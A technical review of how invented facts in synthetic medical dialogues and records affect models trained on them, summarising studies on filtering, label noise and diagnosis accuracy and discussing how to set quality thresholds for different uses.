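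Another option is to rewrite only the faulty lines. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated Chinese consultations about suspected coronary heart disease in *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*. Their program checks for confused roles, skipped questions, contradictions and faulty text, and a small language model scores each dialogue from 1 to 10. Dialogues that have any of these faults or score below 7.2 go back for rewriting, and a new line replaces the old one only if the score improves. Human raters gave the dialogues 9.2 out of 10 for coherence with this step and 8.7 without it.

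The threshold of 7.2 is the average score of real consultations, so a fair number of them would fail. The rules also test only whether a dialogue is internally consistent, so a dialogue in which the patient claimed a penicillin allergy throughout would pass even if no record supported the claim.

Neither project compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, so the benefit of filtering is unknown. Fatehi and colleagues found that adding their accepted notes to 100 real ones raised accuracy in labelling note sections from 78.5% to 97.2%, but the rejected notes might have helped too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a mix of synthetic and real dialogues to play the doctor. A score for how much useful history the model's questions covered rose from 16% to 47% for one model and from 29% to 45% for another, but fell from 36% to 23% for the third.

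### How an added fact affects a training example

An invented penicillin allergy in a dialogue conflicts with the blank allergy field in a form-filling model's target, but it doesn't make a diagnosis label wrong. If the generator adds penicillin allergies equally often to dialogues for every diagnosis, the allergies are unrelated to the label and mostly act as noise for a diagnosis model.

Arm pain is more harmful to a diagnosis model because the generator tends to add it to heart cases. In an invented example, 30% of real heart patients and 5% of other patients have arm pain. The generator adds it to so many heart cases that 80% of the synthetic heart patients have it, while the figure for other patients stays at 5%. If half of all patients have a heart problem, the chance that a patient without arm pain has one is:

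- in real life: 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) = 42%
- in the synthetic data: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95) = 17%

Every label in the synthetic data is correct, but a model trained on that data would rule out a heart problem far too readily when the patient's arm doesn't hurt.

The best evidence on wrong labels comes from relation extraction, in which a model reads a text and lists facts such as a person's date of birth. Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber, in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (2024), distinguish relevant hallucinations, which are facts of a type the model should extract, from irrelevant ones. To imitate relevant hallucinations, they deleted 28% of the labels from a dataset without changing the texts, so the texts stated facts that the labels lacked. To imitate irrelevant ones, they had a Llama 2 model add extra information to the texts.

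| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Labels deleted | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Unrelated text with extractable facts added | 93.1% | 73.0% |
| Irrelevant information added | 92.6% | 91.0% |

Facts without labels lowered recall by 19 or 20 points and barely affected precision. The model had learned to skip facts it should have extracted. A form-filling model could learn to miss real allergies in the same way. Rogulsky and colleagues also found a drop of 39 points on longer documents, but that comparison is less well controlled because it used two versions of a dataset with different labelling.

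*Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025) found that hallucinations did almost no harm to prediction models trained on synthetic tables of health records. The study trained seven kinds of generator on data from 12 health datasets to produce the records. The median hallucination rate was 99.1%, but the largest estimated effect on the prediction models was a drop of 0.0002 in AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

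These results don't conflict, because Pilgram and colleagues count a record as a hallucination if no one in the real population has exactly that combination of values. A copy of the chest-pain record with a pulse of 105 instead of 104 could count, even though it is plausible. With enough columns, nearly every new record is a hallucination by this definition. The generators also produce the outcome together with the other values, so the relationship between them can survive. The study is good evidence that unfamiliar combinations do little harm to prediction, but it doesn't test the effect of invented symptoms that always accompany the same diagnosis. Most of the hallucination rates were also between 98.5% and 100%, which left little variation for measuring an effect.

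### Diagnosis models trained on the ambulance dialogues

Ge and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, on the dialogues from each generation method. In static training the model learns from whole dialogues, and in dynamic training it also learns from versions that stop a few lines early. They tested the models on 60 conversations between people. Each model read the conversations line by line and could change its diagnosis as it went. The table shows the accuracy of the final diagnoses.

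| Training data | 4B, static | 4B, dynamic | 0.6B, static | 0.6B, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 real dialogues | 63.98% | 67.21% | 57.70% | 58.14% |
| Plain prompt | 70.78% | 72.22% | 65.98% | 65.56% |
| Plain prompt with rules | 70.92% | 74.50% | 65.70% | 70.47% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 75.89% | 73.33% | 67.87% | 64.44% |
| Step-by-step prompt with rules | 76.00% | 75.93% | 67.79% | 72.48% |
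| NoteChat | 75.44% | 76.11% | 64.19% | 65.56% |
| Full pipeline | 77.78% | 78.89% | 69.35% | 69.44% |
| Full pipeline and 89 real dialogues | 82.05% | 83.56% | 75.83% | 75.49% |

Better grounding didn't reliably produce a better diagnosis model. NoteChat's concept precision was 12 points higher than the step-by-step prompt's, but its dialogues were no more useful for static training and only slightly more useful for dynamic training. The plain and step-by-step prompts had nearly the same precision, but under static training the 4B model was five points more accurate with the step-by-step dialogues than with the plain ones. The step-by-step dialogues were much more realistic, which may have mattered more than their added facts.

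NoteChat may also have been at a disadvantage because its dialogues average about 3,300 tokens and the training input could hold only 2,048. The model probably wasn't trained on the last third or more of a typical NoteChat dialogue. Dialogues from the plain prompt, the step-by-step prompt and the pipeline average fewer than 1,000 tokens. The comparison therefore can't show that grounding is unimportant.

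The test set, with 60 conversations, is too small to separate most of the methods. Each conversation is worth 1.7 points, so with the 4B model and static training, the pipeline beats the step-by-step prompt by about one conversation and the plain prompt by about four. Even if four diagnoses improved and none got worse, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. Some of the figures, including 70.78%, also cannot be averages of three runs over 60 conversations, so the scores may leave out conversations in which the model never settled on a diagnosis.

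Training on the pipeline's data gave the highest accuracy of any synthetic dataset in three of the four settings, but both prompts with rules gave higher accuracy in the fourth. The effect on stability was more consistent, as models trained on the pipeline's data had the lowest share of unnecessary changes of diagnosis of any synthetic dataset in all four settings. For the 4B model with static training, the share was 48%, compared with 54% to 65% for the other methods.

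Adding the 89 real dialogues to the pipeline's data raised accuracy by four to six points, though they made up only 2% of the combined set. Replacing the plain prompt's data with the pipeline's had raised it by about as much. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain as much from collecting a few dozen real conversations as from building a better filter.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of added facts, because the dialogues each method produces also differ in length, style and omissions. A cleaner experiment would be to insert unsupported facts into one set of dialogues at several rates, train a model on each version and test all the models on real conversations. Typical symptoms and random details should be inserted separately, since only the typical symptoms would distort the link between symptoms and diagnosis.

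### Fine-tuning on text with unsupported claims

Training on unsupported claims seems to harm a model more when it has to write text. When Seethakantha and colleagues also fine-tuned their Llama model on discharge instructions written by clinicians, its hallucinations nearly doubled.

| Version of the model | Unsupported items | Contradicted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' text | 50 | 7 |
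| Trained to prefer corrected summaries | 7 | 8 |

The whole increase was in unsupported items. Invented procedures rose from 2 to 11 and invented medications from 1 to 8, while the raters found the writing more fluent. A likely cause is that clinicians know more about a patient than what is in the section of the chart the model receives, so a model trained on their text learns to add details that aren't in its input. Seethakantha and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

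Training on pairs of summaries produced the lowest count of unsupported items. Each pair contained the model's first summary and a version revised with a detector's reports, and the training taught the model to prefer the revised version. Developers could similarly pair a dialogue draft that fails a check with its corrected version, and train the generator on these pairs to add fewer unsupported facts. With summaries, the method cut unsupported items by two-thirds but did not reduce contradictions, which would still need a separate check.

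*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests filtering in a more controlled way. Three older models, each with about 7 billion parameters, wrote descriptions of medical terms, and a program split the descriptions into single claims. The researchers selected claims in different ways, kept the training texts equally long and fine-tuned each model on claims selected from its own descriptions. The table shows the share of correct claims when the models described new terms.

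| Claims kept for training | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 41.1% | 47.9% | 41.2% |
| Claims supported by Wikipedia | 60.9% | 54.6% | 57.9% |
| Claims the model itself represents as true | 68.8% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

Removing unsupported claims improved accuracy by 7 to 20 points. A small classifier that reads the model's internal activity worked best, but it can't verify facts about a patient, which only the record can confirm.

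Text written by people isn't necessarily safer. In the same experiment, all three models did worse when trained on Wikipedia's own text than on supported claims they had written themselves. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), a study of product support, found that training on answers from language models could produce fewer hallucinations than training on answers from crowd workers. It also found that manual and automatic cleaning led to similar factual accuracy. If that holds for clinical dialogues, it may be better for reviewers to audit a sample than to correct every line.

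### Setting the threshold for the intended use

When dialogues are used to train a model to fill in forms, the useful measure is the share of each field's mentions that have no entry in the target form. Suppose 50 of 1,000 dialogues contain an invented drug allergy and another 200 contain one that the record lists. Only 5% of the dialogues are faulty, but the target form is blank for 20% of the allergy mentions (50 of 250), which is not far below the 28% of labels that Rogulsky and colleagues deleted. If only 50 records listed an allergy, the same 50 invented allergies would be half of the mentions. Fields that are rarely filled in therefore need a much stricter limit on the share of faulty dialogues.

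The developer can also correct the form instead of the dialogue. Adding "penicillin" to the allergy field makes the pair consistent. The pair no longer describes the original patient, but that doesn't matter if the model is only being trained to write down what people say. Any allergy that the checker overlooks will still be missing from the form.

A developer training a model to predict diagnoses can tolerate scattered additions, such as an ibuprofen tablet, more easily than the loss of a main symptom. It makes sense to compare how often each symptom appears in the records and in the dialogues for each diagnosis, since a large gap is a sign of textbook cases. Rare diagnoses need extra care. If the generator added itching to 1% of the ambulance dialogues for patients without an allergic reaction, about 44 of those patients would have an invented itch, while only seven patients had a reaction.

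A simulated patient for practice interviews may need to invent small details. The prompt in *TeleMedBench* allows this only when the details fit the case and it would be clearly implausible for the patient not to know them. The time of the last meal would probably qualify. The same permission would cause errors in data used to train a model to fill in a form with a field for the last meal.

Dialogues used to test a model need the strictest rule, because an error in one can make a correct answer count as wrong. In a test of 60 dialogues, each correct answer marked wrong lowers the score by 1.7 percentage points. A set this small is also practical for people to check in full.

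For each of these uses, the developer can choose between thresholds by training one model on the dialogues that pass a strict rule and another on the same number that pass a looser one, then testing both on real conversations. Using equal numbers separates the effect of cleaner data from the effect of having less of it. However, the test requires many real conversations. Suppose the two models differ in accuracy by five percentage points, and exactly one of them is right in 15% of the conversations. McNemar's test would need about 470 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than three times the 149 that Ge and colleagues had for training and testing combined.
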